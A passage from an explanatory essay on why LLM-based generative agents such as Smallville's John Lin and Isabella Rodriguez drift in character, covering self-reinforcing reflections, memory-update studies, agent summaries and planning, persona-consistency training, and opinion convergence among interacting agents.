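Someone could use the citations to check John's self-image. Tracing them back from entry 74 leads to just five observations, three of them from a single Tuesday. The person checking could also spot an insight that cites something irrelevant, such as a conversation about exercise. Park and colleagues describe no step in which the software or the model makes such a check, so a person would have to do it.

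But the citations leave out the toothache and the seed memory that John loves to help people, because an insight cites only the entries that support it. They also don't show that Tuesday's reflection led John to decline Wednesday's walk. Entry 58 cites the reflection and the refusal side by side, as if they were independent. For each action, the software would have to store a list of the memories that were in the prompt at the time to show the connection. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, keep such lists for agents that do household and shopping tasks, to trace which stored conclusions were in an agent's prompt when it acted.

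A similar loop operates in real people. Someone who comes to think of himself as private may turn down invitations for that reason and become more private. An agent without a self-image would probably be a poor imitation of most people, so the loop is not a flaw in itself. It causes drift when the source person would have remembered the toothache and gone for the walk.

### Agents that learn from their own output

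The best evidence about this loop comes from agents that do tasks, because researchers can measure errors against a task's correct answer. These agents have written notes to themselves since 2023, the year of Smallville, when Shinn and colleagues published Reflexion. This method has an agent write down why an attempt failed and read the note before trying again. The note is about the task rather than the agent's identity, and the next attempt soon shows whether it helped. Such notes can help a lot. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, models using Reflexion completed 52.9% of tasks on average, compared with about 41% for the same models using a standard method without stored notes.

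Errors can spread even if an agent stores no conclusions. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that keep records of their past work and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for each new task. They found that the more a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output, an effect they call experience-following. They measured this with running averages over the whole sequence of tasks, which can make two rising quantities look more closely linked than they are, so the evidence for the effect is somewhat weaker than it appears.

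Their comparison of memory policies is more convincing. An agent that plans routes for a self-driving car succeeded in 40.5% of cases with a fixed memory of 180 correct examples, but in only 32.5% when it added every route it planned to its memory, correct or not. An agent that answers questions about medical records also got worse, falling from 16.9% to 13.0%, while one that detects attacks on networks hardly changed. To check whether errors in the stored routes caused the driving agent's decline, an effect they call error propagation, Xiong and colleagues ran it again with the same retrieved examples but replaced its own past routes with correct ones. The agent that reused its own routes did worse, and when it stored every route, the gap widened as the run went on.

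This mechanism led John to decline the walk. An agent acts on a memory, the action becomes a memory, and later actions follow it. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but the researchers also saw experience-following in larger models.

Wang and colleagues study what happens when agents also store general lessons. They distinguish the direct reuse of a faulty lesson from "error reproduction", in which the lesson influences the agent's actions and the record of those actions then leads the model to write the same faulty lesson again. In their most useful comparison, two versions of an agent both derive guidance from past records, but one discards it after the task and the other stores it for later. The version that discarded its guidance did better in all four settings. With the model Llama-4-Scout, it completed 54.7% of simulated household tasks, compared with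 26.7% for the version that stored it. With a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, the gap on the same tasks was much smaller, at 96.0% compared with 92.7%.

These results show that storing conclusions can do harm, but not how much of the harm comes from faulty lessons leading to new ones. Agents may just have reused the bad lessons they already had. Wang and colleagues find that faulty lessons are associated with earlier faulty ones, but they label a lesson as faulty when it tends to go along with failure, so the association doesn't prove that one lesson caused another.

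*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of basing new conclusions on earlier ones. Models wrote lessons from solved ARC-AGI-style puzzles, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 puzzles in one set without any memory. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its lessons after each. By the tenth pass through the set, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the repeated updating must have caused the decline.

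They also varied how the model was allowed to update its lessons. The table gives GPT-5.4's accuracy on a longer stream of these puzzles.

| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| It could rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| It could only add lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| It could add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| It could only add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
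| It kept the solutions and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Reflection in Smallville is most like the setup in the table's second row, because the software never edits or deletes a reflection and earlier reflections can appear in the prompt for new ones. Hiding the earlier lessons while the model wrote new ones raised accuracy from 50% to 70%, which is the most direct measurement of the loop so far. Zhang and colleagues call rewriting lessons the most damaging step, but their figures don't settle this, because banning it gained 6.8 points when the model could otherwise only add lessons and 20.8 when it could also delete them. The table covers one model on one kind of puzzle.

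Their diagnosis also fits John's case. When a model turns episodes into a lesson, it often drops the conditions under which the lesson holds, so the lesson seems to apply everywhere. A lesson that kept the condition, such as "John avoids people when he is in pain," would have been accurate and harmless. Models also tend to fit their lessons too closely to a narrow set of examples, which could be a problem for an agent like Klaus, who spends most of his time on one project.

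The problem also affects more capable models. Zhang and colleagues let four such models manage their own memories, which they could freely inspect, revise and delete. All four improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5, for example, started at 78% without memory, reached 80%, and ended at 68%. Only Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its starting point, rising from 40% to a peak of 58% before falling to 48%.

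These findings should be applied to simulated people with caution, for two reasons. The puzzle-solving agents mostly read their lessons in place of the original record, or in competition with it, whereas Smallville keeps every observation, so a later search can still find the ones that contradict a reflection. A puzzle also has one right answer, while a character can develop in several plausible ways, so a conclusion that would stop an agent from solving a puzzle might only make John a bit quieter. But an agent that draws a wrong lesson about a puzzle fails and can learn from the failure, while a simulated person may get no such correction, because acting on a wrong belief about oneself can make it true.

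### Whether later events correct a conclusion

Later experience can change a stored conclusion. *Use and Disuse* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated household that ran out of allowed actions while looking for an apple and a potato. It found both kinds of object in later episodes, and as the model updated its memory, it came to attribute the early failures to the amount of searching involved. The paper reports this as a case from a single run, so it shows only that such corrections can happen.

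The correction depended on the potato turning up. John's belief that he prefers his own company makes him decline invitations, so he has fewer of the pleasant evenings that might contradict it. A persistent friend could still persuade him to go out, but Smallville's agents are so polite and cooperative that they may well accept his first refusal.

The same paper reports that memories lose detail when they are repeatedly updated. An item about using a desk lamp gained support from several kinds of object, but the final version kept the general statement without listing those objects. An episode involving a remote control lost its details altogether. Smallville preserves the evidence better because its pointers lead back to observations that the software never deletes.

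Deleting a faulty conclusion does not undo its effects. If a developer removed the reflection that John has been avoiding people, the two later reflections and the declined walk would remain. Wang and colleagues state formally that deleting a stored lesson leaves in place both the lessons derived from it and the records of what the agent did under its influence. With Smallville's pointers, a developer could find and remove the later reflections, but not identify the walk. Summarising the conversation does not seem to remove drift either. *ContextEcho*, the study of drift in long coding sessions, examined 169 occasions on which the software replaced the earlier conversation with a summary. On average, the measured drift changed by −0.03, within the margin of 0.08 that the researchers had chosen in advance as negligible.

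How often agents reflect also apparently affects how many of them change. In the simulation by Ng and colleagues, agents reflect when total importance reaches a threshold that the developer picks. Only then can they rewrite their profiles, which list their values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. In runs of 40 time steps, five of the 25 agents rewrote their profiles with a threshold of 40, two with a threshold of 80, and one with Smallville's threshold of 150. This difference is largely mechanical, since a lower threshold gives agents more chances to revise, and there was only one run per threshold, with one model.

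Ng and colleagues also describe an agent called Hale, a self-interested survivor in a desert, who rewrote his profile five times in one run without completing a single trade. The revisions drew increasingly fine distinctions between what he did and how he conducted himself, and eventually described him as "capable of self-deception". Only eight of the 75 profiles in the threshold study changed at all, although many agents died before they had much chance to reflect.

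### Ways to weaken the loop

Wang and colleagues break the process into three probabilities, which are useful for comparing remedies. Let q be the probability that the evidence for a new conclusion includes a record made while an earlier faulty conclusion was in the prompt. Let α be the probability that the new conclusion is faulty in that case, and η the probability that the software then stores it. The probability that one round of reasoning produces and stores a faulty conclusion from such evidence is

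q × α × η

In Smallville, η is 1 because the software stores every insight. With invented values of 0.5 for q and 0.2 for α, one insight in ten would be a stored error of this kind, or about one error a day for an agent that writes ten insights a day. The formula covers a single step and does not imply that errors multiply, since a faulty conclusion might have no further influence.

The most drastic remedy is to set η to 0. In Wang and colleagues' design, the agent keeps its records, works out guidance when a task calls for it, and then discards the guidance. Averaged over three models and three kinds of task, this design succeeded 59.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for agents that retrieved their raw records without deriving guidance and 49.0% for agents that stored only their lessons. Maria could have answered the birthday question this way, by gathering her memories of Wolfgang, inferring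 what he liked, and storing nothing. But the agent would have to infer its character again each time, and it might reach a different view of itself from one day to the next. John's declined walk would also stay in the record, although he might have accepted the invitation if the prompt had contained no stored reflection.

A developer could instead screen reflections before storing them. When Xiong and colleagues' driving agent stored only routes close to the correct one, its success rate rose from 40.5% to 50.9%. When a language model decided which routes were good enough to store, the rate was 37.0%, lower than when the agent stored no new routes, although the same approach helped the medical agent a great deal. So having a model approve its own conclusions may not be enough, especially if the reviewer also has no information about the toothache.

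The software could lower q by leaving reflections out of the search when the model writes new ones. Every reflection would then be based directly on observations, much as in the puzzle experiment where hiding the earlier lessons helped. Klaus's tree would be only one layer high, and he might never form a view of himself as broad as being highly dedicated to his research. The search would still return observations that an earlier reflection had influenced. Zhang and colleagues suggest making general conclusions optional and keeping the original episodes as evidence. Models given that choice mostly kept the episodes, and they did about as well when they could not write general lessons at all.

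Lowering α means drawing better conclusions from the same evidence. The prompt could ask for entries both for and against each insight, so the toothache could appear. It could also include the character's original description. Ng and colleagues show their agents both the original and current profiles whenever they reflect, but warn that the comparison itself may suggest to an agent that it should have changed.

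Each of these checks needs something to check against. John is invented, so a developer could only compare "finds customers tiring" with his one-paragraph description. Even if the two conflict, the reflection might be accurate after a month of difficult customers. With an agent based on a real person, the developer could ask that person whether the reflection is true.

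## The self-description and plans that carry an agent from one day to the next

A reflection about John Lin influences what he does only when a search returns it. The agent summary, a short self-description, needs no search because the software puts it at the start of the prompts for planning John's day, deciding how he reacts to what he sees, choosing where he goes, and writing his side of a conversation. A mistake in the summary can therefore affect almost everything he does.

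### How the software writes the summary

Park and colleagues describe the procedure in an appendix. The software searches the agent's memory stream with three queries, about the character's core characteristics, his current daily occupation, and his feeling about his recent progress in life. After each search, it prompts the model to summarize the results in a sentence or two. It then combines the three summaries with the character's name, age and innate traits, and uses this description until it writes a new version. Park and colleagues say the software updates the description at regular intervals, but they don't specify how long the intervals are.

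The table shows the parts of the summary for John's son Eddy, as they appear in the prompt that plans his day.

| Part of the summary | Eddy's version | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Name and age | Eddy Lin, 19 | Copied unchanged |
| Innate traits | Friendly, outgoing, hospitable | Copied unchanged |
| Core characteristics | A music student who loves exploring different styles and wants to expand his knowledge | Rewritten from memory |
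| Daily occupation | Working on a composition for class and studying music theory | Rewritten from memory |
| Feeling about progress | Excited about the composition, but wants more hours in the day for it | Rewritten from memory |

The only fixed description of Eddy's character is three adjectives that would also fit many other residents of the town. The rest of the summary changes as new records enter the memory stream.

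The rewritten parts can easily become generic. Eddy is "always looking for ways" to expand his knowledge, John's seed description has him always looking for ways to make getting medication easier, and the animator Abigail Chen introduces herself as always looking for new ways to combine art and technology. All three descriptions express the same eagerness and differ only in subject matter.

However, if the regular searches reset recency as other retrievals do, each new summary makes the traits it draws on easier to find again. In the earlier example of the pharmacy's opening hours, John's trait would rank above yesterday's conversation nearly all the time if a new summary used it once a day.

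But mistaken reflections benefit in the same way. "John Lin is a private man who finds customers tiring", the conclusion that began with a toothache, probably resembles a query about John's core characteristics more closely than "John Lin loves his family very much" does. Once the mistaken reflection is in the summary, one bad night influences John's plans and conversations even when no search returns that reflection.

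The software writes each summary from the memory stream without giving the model the previous version, so a badly worded summary isn't the starting point for the next one. In the puzzle experiments, by contrast, GPT-5.4 started each rewrite of the lessons from the previous version. A bad summary can still influence later ones indirectly, because what John did under it stays in the stream.

The query about feelings puts the agent's current mood into the summary. A person's mood should affect what they say, but the software reuses the same summary until the next update, so an agent could still be downcast hours after receiving good news. The model may also describe a passing state as if it were a trait. In the version of generative agents included in LangChain, a software library for building applications with language models, the developer enters a character's permanent traits. The documentation's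 example is Tommie, a 25-year-old whose traits are "anxious, likes design, talkative". The software stores a separate summary, which it regenerates by default once an hour has passed.

After a few observations, the summary in LangChain's example describes Tommie as "a tired and hungry person" who is moving into a new home. It mentions his childhood dog, the neighbours' cat and the noisy road, but not anxiety or design. According to the documentation, the summary is rudimentary and should improve with more observations, which seems likely. Until then, little besides his fixed line of traits distinguishes Tommie from anyone else who has just moved house.

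### What the released code keeps

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a larger fixed part than the paper's appendix suggests. It says that a "scratch" file defines each agent's personality, listing the character's name, age, innate traits, learned traits and lifestyle, and that the software includes this description in every prompt. A lifestyle entry could record, for instance, that a character goes to bed late, which the three adjectives could not.

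The code that Park and colleagues released also uses the scratch file as the agent's short-term memory, which includes the current time and the agent's position on the map. When someone saves a simulation, the software writes this file to disk along with the memory stream and what the agent knows about places. A new simulation normally starts as a copy of a saved one. Anyone who continues from Thursday's save therefore gets the John who finds customers tiring. To recover the original John, they have to go back to a save from before the toothache.

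At every step, the code checks whether a new day has begun for an agent by comparing the date in the scratch file with the date in the game. If the dates differ, or if the simulation has just started, the code sets up a long-term plan for the day. In each step, the agent perceives its surroundings, retrieves memories, plans, reflects and acts, in that order. Because reflection comes after planning, a conclusion that the agent draws in the first step of the morning comes too late for that day's initial plan, although it can influence later changes to the plan.

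### How the software plans a day

Park and colleagues introduced planning because the model repeated actions when it chose each one separately. When they gave it Klaus Mueller's background and the time and asked for his next action, it had him eat lunch at 12:00, 12:30, and 1:00. Each lunch was a sensible choice for a student at midday.

With a plan, Klaus reads over lunch at the café at noon, works on his paper in the library at 1:00, and goes for a walk in the park at 3:00. The software makes such a plan in stages:

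1. It prompts the model with the agent summary, an outline of the previous day and today's date, and the model divides the day into five to eight chunks. Eddy's chunks include classes from 10:00 am, composing from 1:00 to 5:00 pm, and dinner at 5:30. The software saves this outline in the memory stream.
2. The model divides the chunks into hours. Eddy begins his afternoon by brainstorming ideas for the composition and takes a break at 4:00.
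3. The model divides the hours into actions of 5 to 15 minutes. At 4:00 Eddy has a light snack, at 4:05 he takes a short walk, and at 4:50 he tidies his workspace.

Each entry in the plan has a place, a starting time and a duration. The software fills in details only for the near future, because the rest of the plan is likely to change. In *Architecting Generative Agents*, a lecture for a Stanford course, Park (2024) describes the planning prompt more simply, as a summary of the agent and its current status.

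At each time step, the software prompts the model to decide whether the agent should continue with its plan or react to what it has just observed. A painter who notices his own easel will probably continue. When John sees Eddy in the garden and the model suggests a conversation, the software rewrites John's plan from that moment on. Eddy then observes John's greeting, which can change his plan too. Park and colleagues suggest that a later version could replace only the parts of a plan that need to change.

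All agents go through this same procedure, but how someone handles interruptions, such as whether they put down their work whenever a colleague walks past, is often a large part of their character. In Smallville, differences of this kind have to come from the summary or the retrieved memories, and "friendly, outgoing, hospitable" does little to make the model have Eddy finish a difficult passage before he answers his father.

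### Why consistent actions are not a consistent character

If Klaus eats three lunches, his behavior is inconsistent, but he is still the same studious young man. An agent's character can also change while its behavior stays consistent. John could open his pharmacy counter at nine every morning, eat one lunch and go home on time while changing from a man who loves to help people into one who finds them tiring. His plan would look the same throughout because it records what he does, but little about his reasons or attitude.

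Plans do preserve routine, which is one part of character. Today's planning prompt includes yesterday's outline, and the experiments with task-solving agents suggest that models tend to follow such examples. An agent that got up at 7:00 yesterday will therefore probably do so today. But the agent can also copy an odd day in the same way. Plans preserve less frequent habits less reliably. If a character visits her mother every Sunday, Saturday's outline won't mention it, so she will visit only if the summary mentions it or the model happens to suggest it.

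Plans can also exaggerate a character. Klaus's summary emphasises his research, so the model plans a day of research, which the next summary will probably emphasise too. In his interview at the end of the two days, Klaus said he would be working on his paper at the library at 6:00 pm and probably studying for it at 10:00 pm. His deadline could explain both answers, but if he kept the same schedule for a month after it, that would be a sign of caricature.

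The interview also contains a small contradiction. Klaus said that he typically wakes up at 7:00 am on weekdays, but also that he would get out of bed at 6:00 that day. He may have had an early start, or the model may have answered one question from a general idea of Klaus and the other from his plan. Nothing in the procedure ensures that the two agree.

### Keeping the description fixed or letting it change

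If someone robs the pharmacy, and a real person like John would be wary of strangers for a long time afterwards, a developer has to decide how much the agent's self-description should change.

The simplest choice is to repeat a fixed self-description in every prompt. John's prompt then always includes his love of helping people, however many entries about shelves and weather he accumulates, and a mistaken reflection cannot change it. He can still remember the robbery, but his self-description can never include how it affected him. He will seem wary only if a memory search happens to return the event, so he might be nervous with one customer and completely at ease with the next.

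A fixed text also doesn't guarantee steady behaviour, as the fifty-agent experiment with swapped memories showed. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) repeated the description, prompted their models at every turn to stay in role, and regenerated replies that fell out of role. The simulated people still often contradicted their personas.

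A summary regenerated from memory can include the robbery, so John could begin to describe himself as more careful with strangers. This approach gives the agent the most room to learn, but it preserves only what the three searches return and the model includes. If the new summary covers only the robbery, John may lose his kindness along with his trust in strangers. Park and colleagues did not test the summary separately from the rest of the architecture, so their ratings don't show whether regenerating it keeps a character steadier than a fixed text would.

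### Training a model to stay in character

Both approaches change the prompt. A developer can also train the model itself, which might help with habits from earlier training. Abdulhai and colleagues point out that instruction-tuned models are often too cheerful to play a depressed patient, so the patient may be "cured" after a single exchange. A simulated high-school student may likewise start to reason like a postgraduate.

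They used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The training is "multi-turn" because the model receives the whole conversation so far before each reply. One model played a patient, a student or a chat partner, and a second played the therapist, the teacher or the other person in the chat. Only the first model, which played the simulated person, was trained on the scores.

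A further language model acted as judge and supplied the scores, using one of three measures:

- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of the character's lines that fit its persona description.
- Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines, not counting the first, that conflict with no earlier line.
- Q&A consistency uses a set of questions about the persona. After every turn, the judge infers the character's answers from the conversation so far and compares them with the answers in the description. The score is the share that match.

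To see how these measures differ, suppose John speaks ten lines in a conversation. In his second line he says he loves helping customers, and in his last two he says he can't stand them. The last two lines conflict with his description, so prompt-to-line consistency is 8/10, or 0.80. They also conflict with his second line, so line-to-line consistency is 7/9, or 0.78. Now suppose there are five questions about John, and only the one about customers gets a wrong answer, after each of the last two turns. Q&A consistency is then 48/50, or 0.96. This score stays high even though John has reversed the main trait in his description, because the other four answers still match.

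Abdulhai and colleagues report that training reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. For example, if 20% of a character's lines conflicted with its description before training, fewer than 9% would afterwards. They also report that their method worked better than either prompting alone or supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations. They checked the measures against human judgments, so the improvement probably isn't just the result of errors by the judge.

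Greater consistency may not mean better imitation of people. Klaus could get a perfect score for prompt-to-line consistency by mentioning gentrification in every line, because the measure doesn't penalize caricature. He could also get a perfect line-to-line score by repeating himself. The personas also have no source person to compare them with, so a model can learn to follow an inaccurate description more closely.

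The measures also penalize appropriate change. A simulated patient shouldn't become cheerful after one exchange, but patients in successful therapy do eventually feel better. Prompt-to-line consistency compares every line with the original description, so it would give a lower score to a patient who improved slowly and plausibly, or to John if he became wary after the robbery. A developer could update the description first, but then something other than the training would have to determine how John had changed.

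The trained model still needs a description of the character in its prompt. The training teaches the model to follow such descriptions, so it supplements a fixed text or a regenerated summary more than it replaces either. A character built into a model can still drift, as happened in *ContextEcho*'s coding sessions.

A developer could combine the approaches by training the model to follow its description, keeping the traits fixed, and regenerating only the occupation and feelings. After the robbery, John would still love to help people, but for now he would feel uneasy around strangers. This would imitate a person well for the first few weeks. If he were still uneasy a year later, the developer would have to decide whether to move the unease from his feelings to his traits, and the summary procedure has no rule for that.

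## How other agents change an agent's character

A conversation can change how an agent describes itself, just as a robbery can, and Smallville's agents talk throughout the day. The clearest case is Isabella Rodriguez, who was organising the Valentine's Day party. Other agents suggested ideas such as a Shakespearean reading session and a professional networking event. Park and colleagues note that these ideas did not match her interests or character, but she rarely said no. When later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it and had also been exploring ways to promote creativity and innovation in her community.

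Nothing dramatic had happened to Isabella. She had just been polite to people for two days.

### How a suggestion becomes an interest

Park and colleagues' architecture suggests a likely explanation for the change, though they do not trace it step by step. Suppose a customer suggests the reading session to Isabella. To write her reply, the software gives the model her agent summary, a summary of her memories of the customer, and the conversation so far. Unless one of these mentions that she dislikes Shakespeare, nothing in the prompt points to a refusal, and the model tends to write agreeable replies anyway. So Isabella tells the customer it is a wonderful idea.

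The conversation then goes into Isabella's memory stream. One entry quoted in the paper records that Isabella and Maria Lopez are conversing about planning the party, but not who had which idea. An entry in this format about a Shakespearean reading would link Isabella and the customer equally to literature.

The software can later retrieve this entry when Isabella plans the party, when someone asks her about books, or when it searches for her core characteristics to rebuild her summary. If the new summary describes her as interested in literature, the next suggestion of a poetry evening will now fit her character.

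Other memory designs keep better track of who said what. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (Xiao, Yin and Shan, 2023) describes a simulated island town with more than a hundred agents. When an agent called Karl talks to his grandson Tuvva, the software stores what Karl learned in an entry that begins "I know from Tuvva that". Such entries could help the model tell a customer's tastes from Isabella's, though a later summary could still omit the name.

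### Separating the model from the memory

Instruction tuning may well have made Isabella too agreeable, as Park and colleagues suspected, but her new interest probably also depended on her memory. Without a memory, she would have accepted the reading session and known nothing about it in the next conversation. If she had been less agreeable, she would have stored a refusal instead.

The interview alone may also explain the answer. "Do you like English literature?" invites a yes, and Isabella could have agreed with the researchers for the same reason she agreed with customers. Her remark about creativity and innovation suggests that she had retrieved something about the networking event, but GPT-3.5 might have written the same for almost any friendly café worker.

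The easiest way to find out would be to ask Isabella the same question before the simulation starts and, after it ends, to ask about an interest nobody had suggested to her, such as marine biology. If she said she was very interested in marine biology too, her answer about literature would be poor evidence that other agents had changed her.

A researcher could test the memory design by deleting the entries about literature and repeating the interview, with the model and the conversations unchanged. They could test the tuning by rerunning the town with a less agreeable model. The second test is harder to control, because a model without instruction tuning may also be worse at following a character description. The best approach would be to train two versions of one model that differ only in how readily they agree.

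Researchers already make edits of this kind in Smallville. To find the causes of group behaviour in simulations, *CAMO* (2026) changes agents' memories, the public information available to them and their opportunities to meet, without writing any rules for how they should behave. It studies coordination among agents, but the same edits would work for studying Isabella's taste in books.

### How much contact the agents had

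Park and colleagues describe only one changed interest, Isabella's, so it is unknown how common such changes were. They did measure how much contact the agents had. Over the two days, the number of agents who knew about the party rose from one to thirteen, and the number who knew Sam Moore was running for mayor rose from one to eight.

The researchers also asked every agent whether it knew of every other agent, and counted two agents as connected if each knew of the other. Network density is the share of possible pairs that are connected:

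density = 2 × connections / (agents × (agents − 1))

Over two days, the density of the agents' network of acquaintances rose from 0.167 to 0.74. With 25 agents there are 300 possible pairs, so the number of connected pairs rose from about 50 to 222, and the average agent went from knowing four others to knowing almost eighteen.

Conversations that spread news among agents can also spread opinions. Learning that Sam is running for mayor does not change anyone's character, but agents also tell each other what they think of him. In one conversation, Tom Moreno tells Isabella that he doesn't like Sam and thinks he is out of touch with the community. In another, Tom tells John Lin that Sam has been working hard in the community and has a good chance. John tells a user posing as a reporter that he, Yuriko and Tom have all agreed to vote for Sam. The paper presents these as separate examples and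 does not give their order, so Tom may have changed his mind, or he may have agreed with whoever he was talking to.

### Students who change clubs

In *Lyfe Agents*, Kaiya, Naim and colleagues (2023) measured influence more directly by interviewing agents before and after they met. Their agents run on GPT-3.5 and live in a simulated Japanese town. In one scenario, eight students are choosing a school club. Lorenzo's goal is to start an anime club and Julian's is to start a soccer club, while the other six have at most a preference. The researchers asked each student which club they wanted to join, three times before the simulation and three times after each of six runs.

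After the agents met, Julian chose soccer in 89% of interviews and Lorenzo chose anime in 78%. Lorenzo had chosen anime in only one of his three earlier interviews, so meeting the others seems to have made him more like the character the researchers had intended.

Fatima changed more. She likes music, and her memory initially contained nothing about anime or soccer, but after the simulations she chose the anime club in 56% of interviews. Her best friend Yi, who has a crush on a boy who likes anime, Arjun, chose it about 60% of the time. Aaliyah, who also started without a preference for either club, chose it only 22% of the time. Kaiya and colleagues classified Fatima's earlier answers as indecisive, but this category included any club other than anime and soccer, so she may already have wanted a music club.

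Fatima's case is more reassuring than Isabella's. It is normal for a student to join a club because a best friend is joining, and it does not mean Fatima now believes she has always loved anime. The influence also followed the friendships in the agents' backstories, whereas Isabella seems to have agreed with nearly everyone.

The club founders may have stayed steady largely because of the software's design. The software keeps a running summary of recent events for each agent and prompts the model to emphasise whatever is new or relevant to the agent's goal. Julian's goal was to start a soccer club, so the summary would have kept directing the model back to soccer. An agent whose character consists of tastes and manners, with no goal attached, would get less protection from this design.

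Agents could also lose confidence in what they had seen themselves. In a murder mystery, Dmitri saw Francesco hurry out of a hotel late on the night of the crime. He named Francesco as the main suspect in every interview before the simulation, but in only 67% of them afterwards. The standard deviation is 47 points, as it would be if he named Francesco every time after two-thirds of the runs and never after the rest. But seeing someone hurry out of a hotel is weak evidence of murder, so some doubt was reasonable.

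### Opinions that move towards the model's own

Something other than persuasion can make agents more alike after they talk, as Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*. They gave ten agents personas that included a political leaning, an occupation and an initial opinion on a claim, such as that global warming is a government conspiracy. At each of 100 steps, the software picked two agents at random. One wrote a tweet about the claim, and the other read it and gave its own view, which a separate model converted to a number from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

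The researchers repeated this for 15 topics on which the truth is known. The agents used gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, and checks with GPT-4 and Vicuna-33B gave similar results. Opinions started evenly spread, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49. When the claim was false, the agents mostly came to agree with one another and with the facts, as the average fell to −1.33 and the standard deviation to 0.60.

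However, opinions also tended to move towards the truth when the agents never met and the researchers asked each of them for its opinion ten times. In another run, all ten agents began by strongly believing that global warming was a hoax. Their average opinion at the end was −1.3, although none of them had started with a reason to disagree.

A standard model of human opinion, named after the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen, helps to show why that result is odd. In a simple version, each person's new opinion is a compromise between the group and a personal anchor:

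new opinion = s × group average + (1 − s) × anchor

The number s, between 0 and 1, measures how open the person is to influence. The anchor is normally the person's own starting opinion. Suppose three people rate the seriousness of a problem at 7, 8 and 9 out of 10, and s is 0.5. The group average is 8, so after one round their ratings are 7.5, 8 and 8.5, and later rounds don't change them. The ratings are closer together but still differ, and none can leave the range from 7 to 9, because every new rating is an average of numbers inside it.

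Now suppose that the three agents start with the same opinions as before, but their anchor is the language model's own leaning, which is 3. After one round all three are at 5.5, then at 4.25, then at about 3.6, and they keep approaching 3. Their opinions are now identical and outside the range where they began. Most of this movement comes from the anchor, though the loss of diversity alone might look like conformity.

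Chuang and colleagues' ten believers left their starting range in this way. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) applies the same test to groups of agents that discuss questions with a correct answer. It estimates each agent's anchor from how the agent's answers change. In some model families, the anchor matches the agent's initial opinion and the group stays within its starting range. In others, the anchor lies elsewhere and the agents' weight on the correct answer moves outside the starting range. These agents are not characters with lives and memories, but the paper is good evidence that the problem also affects models later than GPT-3.5 and that the choice of model matters.

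A shift towards the correct answer is usually welcome, but it is a failure if the person being simulated is wrong about something and would stay wrong. Agents' views can also shift on questions that aren't factual. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, had Republican and Democratic agents debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. They also created a "default" agent, described only as "You are an American", to show what the model would say without a political persona. The main results come from a version of GPT-3.5, and two smaller models behaved similarly.

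The agents rated the seriousness of each problem from 0 to 10 as the debate went on. Across 40 debates per topic, the default agent's ratings barely changed, while the partisans' ratings moved towards them, even when the default agent was absent. Most of the change came in the first round, after each agent had spoken once.

The most informative debates were between agents of the same party. When two Republicans debated, both moved towards the model's default position. Agreeableness cannot be the whole explanation for why characters change around other agents, because two agreeable Republicans could have agreed with each other without changing their views. Memory design cannot be the whole explanation either, since these agents had no retrieval or reflection, and every prompt contained their full backstory and the whole debate.

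Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the model but kept the personas the same, which is the kind of experiment needed in Isabella's case. They asked a Republican agent 100 questions, collected 20 answers to each, and trained the open model Mistral 7B on the answers. When they repeated the debates, agents of both parties had shifted in the Republican direction. The default agent's final rating of racism as a problem fell from 8.4 to 5.1 after light training and to 1.9 after heavier training. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by about ten points after the heavier training but by less than two after the light training, so damage to the model is unlikely to explain the shift.

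Agents in groups sometimes become more extreme instead of more moderate. *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024) reports that groups of ChatGPT-based agents moved to extreme positions when they discussed a topic in an echo chamber, among agents who shared their views. Small design choices may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) argues that the way researchers write personas drives polarization in simulated social media. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), which uses small open models, repeats each agent's initial opinion in the prompt every time the agent posts. This probably keeps agents closer to that opinion than mentioning it once would.

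### Whether memory design affects conformity

Chuang and colleagues also compared two kinds of memory: a full log of every tweet an agent had written or read, and a summary that the model updated after each tweet. They modelled the summary on Smallville's reflections, although Smallville keeps the original observations too. They also varied whether the prompt told agents to favour information that supported their beliefs (confirmation bias). The table gives the standard deviation of the final opinions, averaged over the 15 topics.

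| Claim | Confirmation bias | Full log | Running summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | None | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| False | Weak | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| False | Strong | 1.24 | 1.33 |
| True | None | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| True | Weak | 0.95 | 1.23 |
| True | Strong | 1.52 | 1.65 |

Agents with a summary kept more of their differences in all six comparisons, although most of the gaps are small compared with the uncertainty in the figures. Perhaps this is because a summary leaves less of the other agents' wording in the prompt. If so, summarising experience could protect an agent's character from the influence of other agents while exposing it to errors from the agent's own conclusions.

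Confirmation bias had a much larger effect. With the strong version, the agents ended about as divided as they had started. But that prompt instructs an agent to completely dismiss anything that contradicts its beliefs, and very few people do that. A developer who used it to keep Isabella from taking up literature would also keep her from learning that her party clashed with another event.

### Whether long simulations make everyone alike

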